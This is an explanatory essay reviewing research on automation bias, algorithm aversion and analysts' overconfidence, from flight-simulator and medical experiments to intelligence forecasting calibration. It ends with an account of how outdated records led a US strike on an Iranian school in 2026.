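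Experienced pilots made mistakes similar to those of students, who have little at stake in a simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial in which pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Almost all of them shut down the engine, although they later said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. A reviewer's honest account of what she checked may therefore be wrong.

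### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort and usually changes nothing. In the flight experiment, 94 per cent of the aid's instructions were right, so a student who checked every one would nearly always have found the aid correct. Skitka told Aviation Today that "people like to take short cuts". She also suggested that people work less hard when they share a task, and that they may treat the computer as one of the team. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for an event made more errors.

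Adding a second person may not reduce automation bias if shared responsibility is part of the problem. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors. Telling students that they must verify each instruction made no significant difference either. Only students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84), but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

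The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't correct it. In the flight experiment, the joystick needed constant attention, so the students could check the gauges only by looking away from the target.

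People also check less when a system has a good record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. The more accurate system can still be the better choice. Suppose one program is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and a wary reviewer catches half of its errors, while another is wrong in 1 case out of 100 and a relaxed reviewer catches a fifth of its errors. Five errors per 100 cases get past the first reviewer, and 0.8 get past the second. But the second reviewer catches only one error in every 500 cases, so an agency that relies on her as its safeguard overestimates how much protection it has.

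But misplaced trust can't be the whole explanation. The students in the flight experiment followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they guessed that about 82 per cent of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94 per cent.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how about 9,000 adults responded to advice on a military task. The participants lived in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After each answer, they usually received a recommendation and could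 change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from a human analyst or an algorithm, whether that adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They did so slightly more often when the task was harder or the adviser was well tested, and slightly less often if they had done well during practice. They followed the human most among well-tested advisers but the algorithm more among advisers still in training, so the results show no general preference for algorithms.

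The researchers focused mainly on how much people knew about AI. They expected people with no knowledge to distrust it, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to fall somewhere between. Participants with the least background in AI changed their answer after algorithmic advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Few people were at the upper end. About three quarters of participants scored below a third of the maximum, and only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

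The curve shows how readily people took advice, which is different from automation bias, because a change of answer counted the same whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one. The participants were also barely better than guessing at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53 per cent, when guessing would have given 50. It is sensible for people who can hardly tell the aircraft apart to take the adviser's advice when they hear that it has been extensively tested.

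### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and Horowitz worked with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point to repeat the experiment on cadets. Of the 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, 236 took part, for a small bonus on their marks. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where a participant could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

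Kahn and colleagues report two sets of error rates, which at first sight seem to disagree. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent, but a regression puts the figures at 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The difference comes mainly from the denominator. The first pair divides the errors by all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have made this error. The regression uses only the 870 trials with wrong advice. Since the researchers chose at random whether advice was right, about half of it should have been wrong, and halving the denominator nearly reproduces the regression's figures:

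| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of wrong-advice trials, if half the advice was wrong | 18.0% | 7.8% |
| Regression estimate | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The larger figures are more useful because they show how often people follow wrong advice when they get it. The public did so about twice as often as the cadets on either measure.

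The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. People who can identify the aircraft have good reason to keep their answers, so the cadets' advantage might reflect skill with aircraft more than good judgement about AI. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. But five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill, and the cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors.

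Timing also complicates the comparison, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely available. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI had probably changed little, but the second point is a guess. The two groups also differ in nationality, since the public sample came from nine countries. The researchers think West Point's training may explain the cadets' results, but say they can't prove it. In the regression, background in AI did not predict errors, which is some evidence that lessons about AI were not the cause, though military training in general still could be.

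The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret because they appear to include people who had already given the right answer, received matching advice from the AI, and kept their answer. The researchers counted advice as followed only if participants switched answers. By that count, both groups rejected correct advice in nearly half of all trials, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad. But if half the advice was right, the public "rejected" 718 of about 796 correct recommendations, or 90 per cent, and the cadets 89 per cent, which is probably too high to be explained by distrust of a computer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem, that participants may have kept an answer because they were confident in it and not because they distrusted the adviser.

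This could also hide a difference between the groups. Cadets were probably right more often at first, so more of their supposed rejections would have been agreements. They may therefore have been less averse to good advice than the public, although the two percentages are almost the same.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training, but whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made no significant difference, which is roughly how one would want an officer to behave. In the survey afterwards, the cadets were more excited about AI than the public was, but also more worried about its dangers and less inclined to think it more accurate than people.

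### Israeli military personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, asked participants to approve an attack, which neither of the previous experiments did. The researchers built a close copy of a decision system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

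The University of Haifa's description of *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* says that participants would assess intelligence about a target that came either from AI or from human analysts. According to Shereshevsky's summary of the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, which could have led participants to defer to the AI because it seemed objective.

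Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and AI sources. According to the abstract, it also encouraged them to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But closing the gap doesn't necessarily improve decisions. An explanation that overcomes an officer's reluctance is useful if the system has picked the right building, but if it has picked a school, that reluctance might have saved lives. To tell whether explanations help, researchers would need to compare how often people approve correct recommendations, and how often they approve wrong ones, with and without the explanation.

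For the same reason, fewer approvals for the software do not prove algorithm aversion in the strict sense. An officer may be right to doubt a new targeting system more than they would doubt an experienced colleague. The experiments do count against the claim that soldiers give software extra credit because it is software. They provide less evidence about how many errors officers would catch, and Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

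### Doctors, annotators and civil servants

Medical experiments come closer to measuring missed errors, because specialists can establish the right answer beforehand. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

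*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 28 pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their accuracy overall, but it also produced a 7 per cent rate of automation bias, in which a pathologist abandoned a correct initial estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make them more serious.

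These figures do not show that pathologists are less gullible than radiologists. The pathologists formed their own view before they saw the advice, whereas a radiologist who sees a suggestion first may never form a separate opinion. The 7 per cent also counts only correct estimates that the pathologists abandoned, so it would miss a pathologist who was wrong at first and became more confident in the mistake because the AI agreed.

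*Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task, where people label or extract data. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to mark them as wrong. This fits the idea that people check less to save effort, and the same effect could easily occur at work. An analyst who has to fill in a two-page form each time she rejects an alert has a reason to find the alert convincing. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and attitude towards AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic traits.

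Reviewers may also follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person's group, a tendency Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call *selective adherence*. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022) reports their experiment in the Netherlands, in which 904 participants showed this tendency, with no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a human expert. A human reviewer could therefore make a discriminatory system worse by approving outputs that match a prejudice and questioning those that don't.

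Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no selective adherence when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, although people often cite the effect as a finding about officials. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had just become public. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, of fraud. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might return as the memory fades, but the experiment can't show that. They found no evidence in any of their three experiments that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert.

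### Patriot and Vincennes

Writers on military AI often illustrate the two biases with two examples, but the official inquiries only partly support the first and barely support the second. The first, used for automation bias, is the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The second, used for algorithm aversion, is the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board.

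On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew couldn't easily check with anyone else. They had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that it had also mistaken for a missile, killing the pilot.

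The crew made an error of commission by following the wrong classification, but it is harder to say whether they relied on the software more than their information justified. The board found that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had neglected false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the system operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Horowitz and Kahn likewise describe a cascade of human and machine failures in an organisation that defaulted to the automatic settings. A crew that follows its training can make the mistakes typical of automation bias without any lapse of its own. As Kahn and colleagues point out, an organisation is at fault if its procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

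They are less accurate about the Vincennes. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this output. According to the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, Aegis correctly tracked the aircraft's position, speed and altitude but could not determine what type of aircraft it was, which was the crew's job.

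The recorded data showed an aircraft climbing after take-off and sending a civilian transponder code, as an airliner would. But members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the Vincennes, and one reported a military code, which he may have picked up from another aircraft at the airfield. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and it launched its missiles only about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Fogarty thought that stress and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major part.

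The ship's computer produced no conclusion that the crew could have overruled. The crew misread or misreported accurate measurements, apparently because they expected an attack. That is closer to overconfidence in one's own judgement than to algorithm aversion. The accident shows that accurate data on a screen can fail to correct a false belief, so giving reviewers more information may not prevent errors.

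### Will reviewers rubber-stamp the output?

According to Shereshevsky, legal and ethical scholars often assume that people will defer to AI targeting recommendations until human judgement is "little more than a rubber stamp". That prediction depends on people often accepting wrong advice, in real operations as well as in experiments. Many versions also claim that people defer to software more than they would to another person.

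The experiments support the first premise, but they give no single rate. Students who could see perfectly accurate gauges still followed 65 per cent of wrong instructions. Young members of the public followed 18 per cent of the wrong advice about aircraft, and cadets followed 8 per cent. The tasks and counting methods differed, so ranking the groups by these figures would be pointless. People catch some errors, but they miss enough that an agency can't assume review will stop a wrong output.

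The evidence for special deference to software is weak. Cadets responded much the same to a human and an algorithm, the Dutch experiments found no difference, and the Israeli personnel preferred human sources. This is mildly reassuring for an agency deciding whether to replace human analysts with software, because reviewers will probably scrutinise the software at least as closely as they did the analysts.

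Equal trust in human and software recommendations is less reassuring if the software produces far more of them. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. One officer working an eight-hour day could spend about two and a half days on each human-identified target but less than ten minutes on each of the software's. She might trust both sources equally and still check the software's targets far less because she lacks the time. Experiments that show each participant the same number of cases from either source can't detect this.

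The most doubtful part of the argument is whether people behave in operations as they do in the laboratory. Some differences suggest that real reviewers would do worse. In the aircraft experiments about half of the advice was wrong, so an alert participant had good reason to be suspicious. A reviewer at work may see hundreds of correct outputs before the first bad one, and past reliability makes people less careful. She may also have a superior who wants the list finished. But she can call a colleague or ask for another photograph, and she knows that a mistake could hurt somebody. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, although the researchers' own attempt to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect.

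Records from real agencies are also mixed. Staff in European passenger screening reject most of the software's alerts, whereas Michigan's staff were involved in thousands of fraud findings that a later review overturned. The difference may be partly due to the work itself. A screener who sees false matches every day expects them, and she can often clear a passenger by comparing a date of birth. An official judging fraud has no similar record of what the claimant intended.

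## Overconfidence in the analyst's own judgement

The people in those experiments had advice to accept or reject. Even when software gives no advice, it can make an analyst too confident in her own judgement by repeatedly supplying material that seems to fit what she already thinks. This differs from automation bias, in which she would trust the machine too much.

Suppose an investigator suspects a shopkeeper of laundering money. Her search tool lets her go through all 2,000 of his bank transactions from the past five years, but makes no recommendations. She finds 20 odd ones, such as large round sums and late-night deposits, and each makes her more confident that he is guilty. But if 1 per cent of an honest shop's transactions look odd, she should expect to find about 20 even if he is honest. If the average for launderers is 3 per cent, she should expect about 60 if he is guilty, so finding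 only 20 is evidence against laundering. With paper files, she might have read 200 transactions, found two odd ones and kept an open mind.

Analysts are *overconfident* when the confidence they state or act on is higher than the rate at which their judgements prove true. Two old experiments suggest that extra information can cause overconfidence.

### Horse races and a case file

In a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic warned investors about information overload. He drew on his study of eight expert handicappers, who predict horse races from charts of past performance. Each handicapper read a list of 88 facts about a horse, such as the weight it would carry and the days since its last race, and picked the 5 he would most want to know, then the best 10, 20 and 40. He then ranked the top five horses in each of 40 real but disguised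 races four times, with more of his chosen facts each time, and stated how confident he was.

On average, the handicappers were as accurate with five facts as with 40. With more information, three got worse, two got better and three stayed about the same, but all eight became steadily more confident. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy with five facts, but with more they were overconfident. A blog post, *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020), quotes Slovic as saying that they also became less consistent. When they judged the same race twice, their rankings changed more if they had more facts.

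Stuart Oskamp reported a similar result in 1965, in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*. He divided a file on one man's life into four parts, each covering one period, and gave it to 32 people with different amounts of experience in psychology. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the man's personality. Between the first part and the last, their average accuracy rose from 26 to 28 per cent, and their average confidence rose from 33 to 53 per cent.

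One possible reason is that people use less of the information than they think. In another experiment, stock market analysts predicted the growth of 50 securities and then explained how much weight they had given to each factor. A statistical model fitted to their predictions described their decisions better than their own explanations did, and it showed that the predictions depended mostly on a few factors. If the handicappers also relied on a few facts, most of the 40 couldn't have improved their predictions much, but they would have remembered looking at all of them.

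Slovic's study of eight handicappers was large enough to show that extra information raised their confidence, but too small to rule out a slight improvement in their accuracy. All eight became more confident, which would happen only once in 256 experiments if each person's confidence were as likely to fall as to rise. To measure accuracy, the study had 320 predictions of a winner at each level of information. If, say, 20 per cent were right, the margin of error would be more than four percentage points either way, and wider in practice because all eight judged the same 40 races.

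The designs also have weaknesses that a larger sample would not fix. Slovic's handicappers started with the facts they thought most useful, so the later facts would be expected to add little. In both experiments people made the same judgement four times, and some of the added confidence may have come from repetition. Oskamp tested more people than Slovic but used only one case file, and another file might have given a different result.

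### What Heuer told the CIA

Richards Heuer brought these experiments to intelligence analysts. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. One chapter, *Do You Really Need More Information?* (CIA, 1999), questions the assumption that analysts go wrong mainly because they have too little information.

Heuer distinguished four kinds of new information. Suppose an analyst is judging whether an army will attack a neighbouring country, and relies mainly on whether the army has called up its reserves.

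1. She may get more detail about something she has already considered, such as the names of the reserve units.
2. She may learn about something that makes little difference to her judgement, such as a change of defence spokesman.
3. She may learn that a key fact is wrong, for example that the reserves went home last week.
4. She may learn that her idea of how events unfold is wrong, because this army has previously attacked without its reserves.

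The third and fourth kinds of information can make the analyst's judgements more accurate. Heuer thought that most of what analysts receive is of the first two kinds, which hardly affect accuracy but raise confidence because so much data seems to support the conclusion.

Heuer thought that more information was sometimes useful. Analysts follow fairly settled rules when they judge whether a military division is ready to fight, and better data give better answers. They depend much more on their assumptions about a foreign government when they judge what it will do after an unexpected crisis, and they tend to notice what fits those assumptions and explain away what doesn't. Software that finds more documents would help more with the first task than the second. Which documents it finds may also matter, since Heuer noted that contradictory information can lower an analyst's confidence.

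Heuer preferred analysts to work like doctors who list the possible illnesses and then order tests to tell them apart. He cited research in which medical students who focused on thorough information collection made less accurate diagnoses than average. This is weak support for his advice, because students may collect more information when they don't know what to look for. His case generally depended on research about other professions. The CIA chapter argues that the experiments reflect basic human processes, so their findings should apply to analysts too. That is plausible, but intelligence agencies can check it against their own forecasts.

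### The Brier score

The usual measure of a set of forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

where *N* is the number of forecasts, *f* is the probability given to an event, and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

Suppose an analyst gives a ceasefire a 0.9 chance of lasting the month, and it lasts. The squared gap between her forecast and the outcome is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. She also gives a minister a 0.8 chance of resigning, but he stays, so the squared gap is (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. Her Brier score is the average of the two, 0.325, and lower scores are better. Someone who knew nothing and said 0.5 both times would have scored 0.25. With more cautious forecasts of 0.7 and 0.6, she would have scored 0.225.

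Two forecasts can't show whether she is overconfident, because she may have been unlucky with the minister. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 63,000 judgements from 1,894 officers and civilian officials at four military colleges in NATO countries. Most of the questions concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When the officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 57 per cent of the time. Their Brier score for those statements would be about 0.35, and saying 57 per cent instead would have improved it to about 0.25.

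Over all the questions, the officials' average score was 0.280, and about two thirds of them would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time. They did know something, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence worsened their scores more than their knowledge improved them. They were particularly prone to believe false statements. When they gave a statement only a 10 per cent chance, it was true 32 per cent of the time, a gap of 22 percentage points, compared with 33 points at the high end of the scale.

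The officials answered a survey quickly and without research, so Friedman treats the results as a measure of first impressions. He argues that first impressions still matter, because people often revise them too little and because some decisions leave no time for anything else.

### The cautious Canadians

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa from intelligence reports that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011. In the internal versions of the reports, the analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, so "almost certain", for example, meant nine chances in ten. Outside experts later recorded whether each event had happened.

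The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074, where lower is better. Giving every event the same probability, based on how often the events happened overall, would have scored 0.240. About 94 per cent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent. The stated probabilities were still typically about 13 percentage points off, mainly because the analysts were *underconfident*. The correction that best fitted the data, rounded to the analysts' own scale, would have made this office's reports more accurate by turning forecasts of 75 per cent into 90 per cent and forecasts of 90 per cent into certainty. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own record.

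The sample left out many vague forecasts. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers had no clear outcome, and about 16 per cent of all the unconditional forecasts had no number because the analyst had used words like "could" or "might". When the researchers added these groups back one after the other, and treated them as partly or wholly uninformative, the score rose only to 0.090 or 0.097. Barnes had run the division he was studying, which is a reason for caution, although the people who coded the outcomes did not work there.

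Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, objected that the Canadian forecasting questions may have been easy. Tetlock had earlier found that political experts were overconfident, but many of their forecasts were for five or more years ahead. Almost all the Canadian forecasts (96 per cent) were for less than a year ahead, and more than half had perfect or nearly perfect scores (0 or 0.01). Coders rated 55 per cent of the questions as "harder", but they did this after the events, when outcomes tend to look more obvious. Tetlock and Mellers also reported that the best teams in a forecasting tournament achieved similar scores over similar periods. They concluded that nobody had yet shown whether analysts are typically well calibrated.

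Later Canadian research addresses part of the objection. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, covered 2,013 forecasts expressed in words. It again found good calibration and underconfidence, and no support for the idea that easy topics explained them. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reported the same pattern over a decade. Both papers and the original study come from one Canadian research programme, so they are not independent confirmations. American results are less favourable. Friedman cites a study of 199 official US judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons, which were very overconfident at first but improved over time. Another study, of 99 forecasts by US analysts, found overconfidence on some subjects, underconfidence on others and poor calibration overall.

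The Canadian record shows that experts who work with large amounts of material need not be overconfident. It doesn't refute Slovic or Oskamp, because nobody varied how much information the analysts had.

### Why an office might be more careful than its members

Mandel and Barnes think the analysts were underconfident mainly because they were accountable for their forecasts. They had to defend each one to a manager, and they knew that a mistake could embarrass them before senior officials. The pattern of underconfidence is consistent with this explanation. People usually become more overconfident as questions get harder, but these analysts became more underconfident, and they were also more cautious on the subjects that mattered most to policy.

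Review by colleagues may also have helped. A manager checked every forecast, and analysts usually consulted other experts while drafting, so the number in a report was seldom one person's first impression. This review is probably the biggest difference between these analysts and the officials who took Friedman's survey. The analysts also had to choose a number for each forecast. David Mandel writes in Policy Options that this reminded them what their words were supposed to mean. It also allowed Barnes to track their accuracy, which intelligence organisations hardly ever do. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show which of these habits helped, or whether the division just employed unusually good analysts.

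Feedback is another possible explanation. The analysts certainly got criticism from managers before a report went out, but it is much rarer in intelligence to learn months later which forecasts came true. Mandel and Barnes describe the analysts' caution as a useful habit where that later feedback is missing. Heuer also observed that even when an analyst learns she was right, she often can't tell whether she was right for the reasons she gave.

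Even prompt feedback doesn't always improve calibration. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which feedback made no overall difference to the calibration of 69 trainee doctors, who were overconfident on average. A further analysis found that feedback made them less confident about the cases they had diagnosed correctly, where they had already been too cautious.

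*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticises US intelligence agencies for warning all their analysts about overconfidence without first finding out which way they err. Such warnings would make analysts who are already too cautious even more so, and their reports would be less useful. If a large influx of refugees is 90 per cent likely and analysts put it at 60 per cent, the government may not order enough tents. Calibration training therefore has to start from analysts' own scores.

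### Fact-checkers who overruled the software

When an analyst rejects good advice from software, she may be overrating her own judgement or underrating the software. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), an interview published by an MIT research group, describes an experiment that tried to distinguish these causes. Alex Moehring and his colleagues gave fact-checkers an AI tool that estimated how likely a statement was to be true. When the tool was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone. Some overruled it even when it gave a statement a 95 per cent chance of being true.

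The researchers compared the fact-checkers' answers with those of an ideal reasoner who combined both sources of information by Bayes' rule. They divided the difference into overconfidence, which is acting as if one's own information were more accurate than it is, and *AI neglect*, which is acting as if the AI were less accurate than it is.

A fact-checker who overrates her own evidence can reach almost the same answer as one who underrates the AI's, as an invented case shows. The AI gives a statement a 95 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 19 to 1. The fact-checker has other evidence that suggests it is false, with a likelihood ratio of 3 against it. The correct odds are 19 ÷ 3, or 6.3 to 1, a probability of 86 per cent. If she is overconfident and treats her evidence as ten times stronger than it is, with a ratio of 30, she gets odds of 19 ÷ 30, a probability of 39 per cent, and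 marks the statement false. If she weighs her own evidence correctly but treats the AI's odds as only 2 to 1, she gets 2 ÷ 3, or 40 per cent, and also marks it false. Her work without the AI would give a clue to which error she made, because an overconfident fact-checker should be too sure of herself there too.

In the experiment, most of the gap between the fact-checkers and the ideal reasoner came from the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own evidence, although to an observer it would have looked like aversion to algorithms. Telling them how accurate the tool is would therefore address the smaller part of the problem.

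The same kind of analysis led to the opposite conclusion for radiologists. Moehring's team gave more than 225 radiologists an AI tool that was more accurate than about three quarters of them. On average, the tool did not improve their assessments, almost entirely because of AI neglect. Moehring's explanation is that radiologists judge so many X-rays that they learn how far to trust their own reading. They also double-counted evidence by treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. The tool made them more accurate when its prediction was confident, but less accurate when it was uncertain.

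The two experiments differ in much more than the participants' experience, so they don't prove that practice cures overconfidence. Both also used software that returns a probability, whereas a language model that writes paragraphs gives readers no such figure to compare with their own estimate.

### Fluent text from language models

Some writers on intelligence worry that analysts will give too much weight to text from language models because it is well organised and sounds authoritative. Under time pressure, an analyst might accept a coherent explanation without checking it and then feel that she understands the subject. The argument is plausible and resembles Heuer's point about material that adds bulk without adding evidence. But it is a prediction, and testing it requires measuring analysts' confidence and accuracy separately.

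*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (2026) did measure both, for people making workplace decisions with AI advice that was sometimes wrong:

| AI advice | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63% | 53% | 11 points |
| Wrong, stated with low confidence | 56% | 45% | 11 points |
| Wrong, stated with high confidence | 63% | 40% | 22 points |

People were as sure of themselves after confident wrong advice from the AI as after correct advice, though they were right much less often. This would happen if a confident tone made people surer without making them more accurate. But each kind of advice came with its own fixed set of scenarios, and the scenarios with confident wrong advice may have been harder. In the study's main analysis of accuracy, the combined effect of the advice's correctness and its confidence also fell just short of statistical significance (*p*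 = 0.066). The researchers therefore only describe the pattern and do not claim that the AI's confidence caused it.

Confidence is also different from fluency, since a writer can express either certainty or doubt in clumsy or elegant sentences. Researchers could test the effect of fluency directly by giving two groups the same facts and the same stated probability, one in polished prose and the other in rough notes. If the group given polished prose became more confident than the other but no more accurate, the prose would have caused the extra confidence.

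An analyst can make a simpler check on her own work. Suppose the investigator asks a language model for the case against the shopkeeper, and it writes a persuasive page. She can then ask it for the case that he is honest, based on the same 2,000 transactions. If the second page is just as persuasive, the persuasiveness of the first is no evidence against him, because the model would have written it equally well about an honest man.

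## The Minab school strike and other targeting cases

An analyst who guards against overconfidence can still go wrong by relying on a record that is years out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. US military records still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful armed force.

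The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, relies mostly on anonymous officials who took part in the investigation.

### How the school became a target

The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images show that walls and new entrances separated the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings, according to the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

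In 2019 a US analyst noted the changes in a tool that wasn't linked to the main target database, and commanders never saw the note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database, MIDB, as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry and whose automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

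The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old images. If so, the images dated from about 2019 and should have shown the walls, which were already two years old by then. The age of the images therefore can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps nobody looked at them closely, or whoever did had no earlier image for comparison and thought the walls were part of the base.

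Before the war, the site was entered into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that US Central Command (Centcom) used to plan the attack. Maven combines data from more than 150 inputs and can suggest targets and help staff rank them. It received the old classification without the analyst's doubts because the two databases weren't linked, an example of uncertainty absorption. The site became a recommended target for the first day, when planners wanted to cripple the Guard's navy. It isn't clear how much of that recommendation came from Maven and how much came from the planners.

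The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started *target vetting*, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip this check for first-day strikes. The military's civilian-harm team, which looks for civilians near a proposed target, did not review the site.

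### What is public and what rests on unnamed officials

Anyone can examine the satellite images. A United Nations fact-finding mission has concluded that the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that there are reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and in July President Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

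The claims about the 2019 note, the reliance on Maven, the compressed schedule and the missing civilian-harm review all come from unnamed officials. Officials involved in the investigation are well placed to know, but some may prefer to blame software or political leaders instead of their own commands. Several outlets have repeated the claims, including The Straits Times in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* and DeCamp (2026) in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. Both cite Bloomberg's investigation, so they add no independent confirmation.

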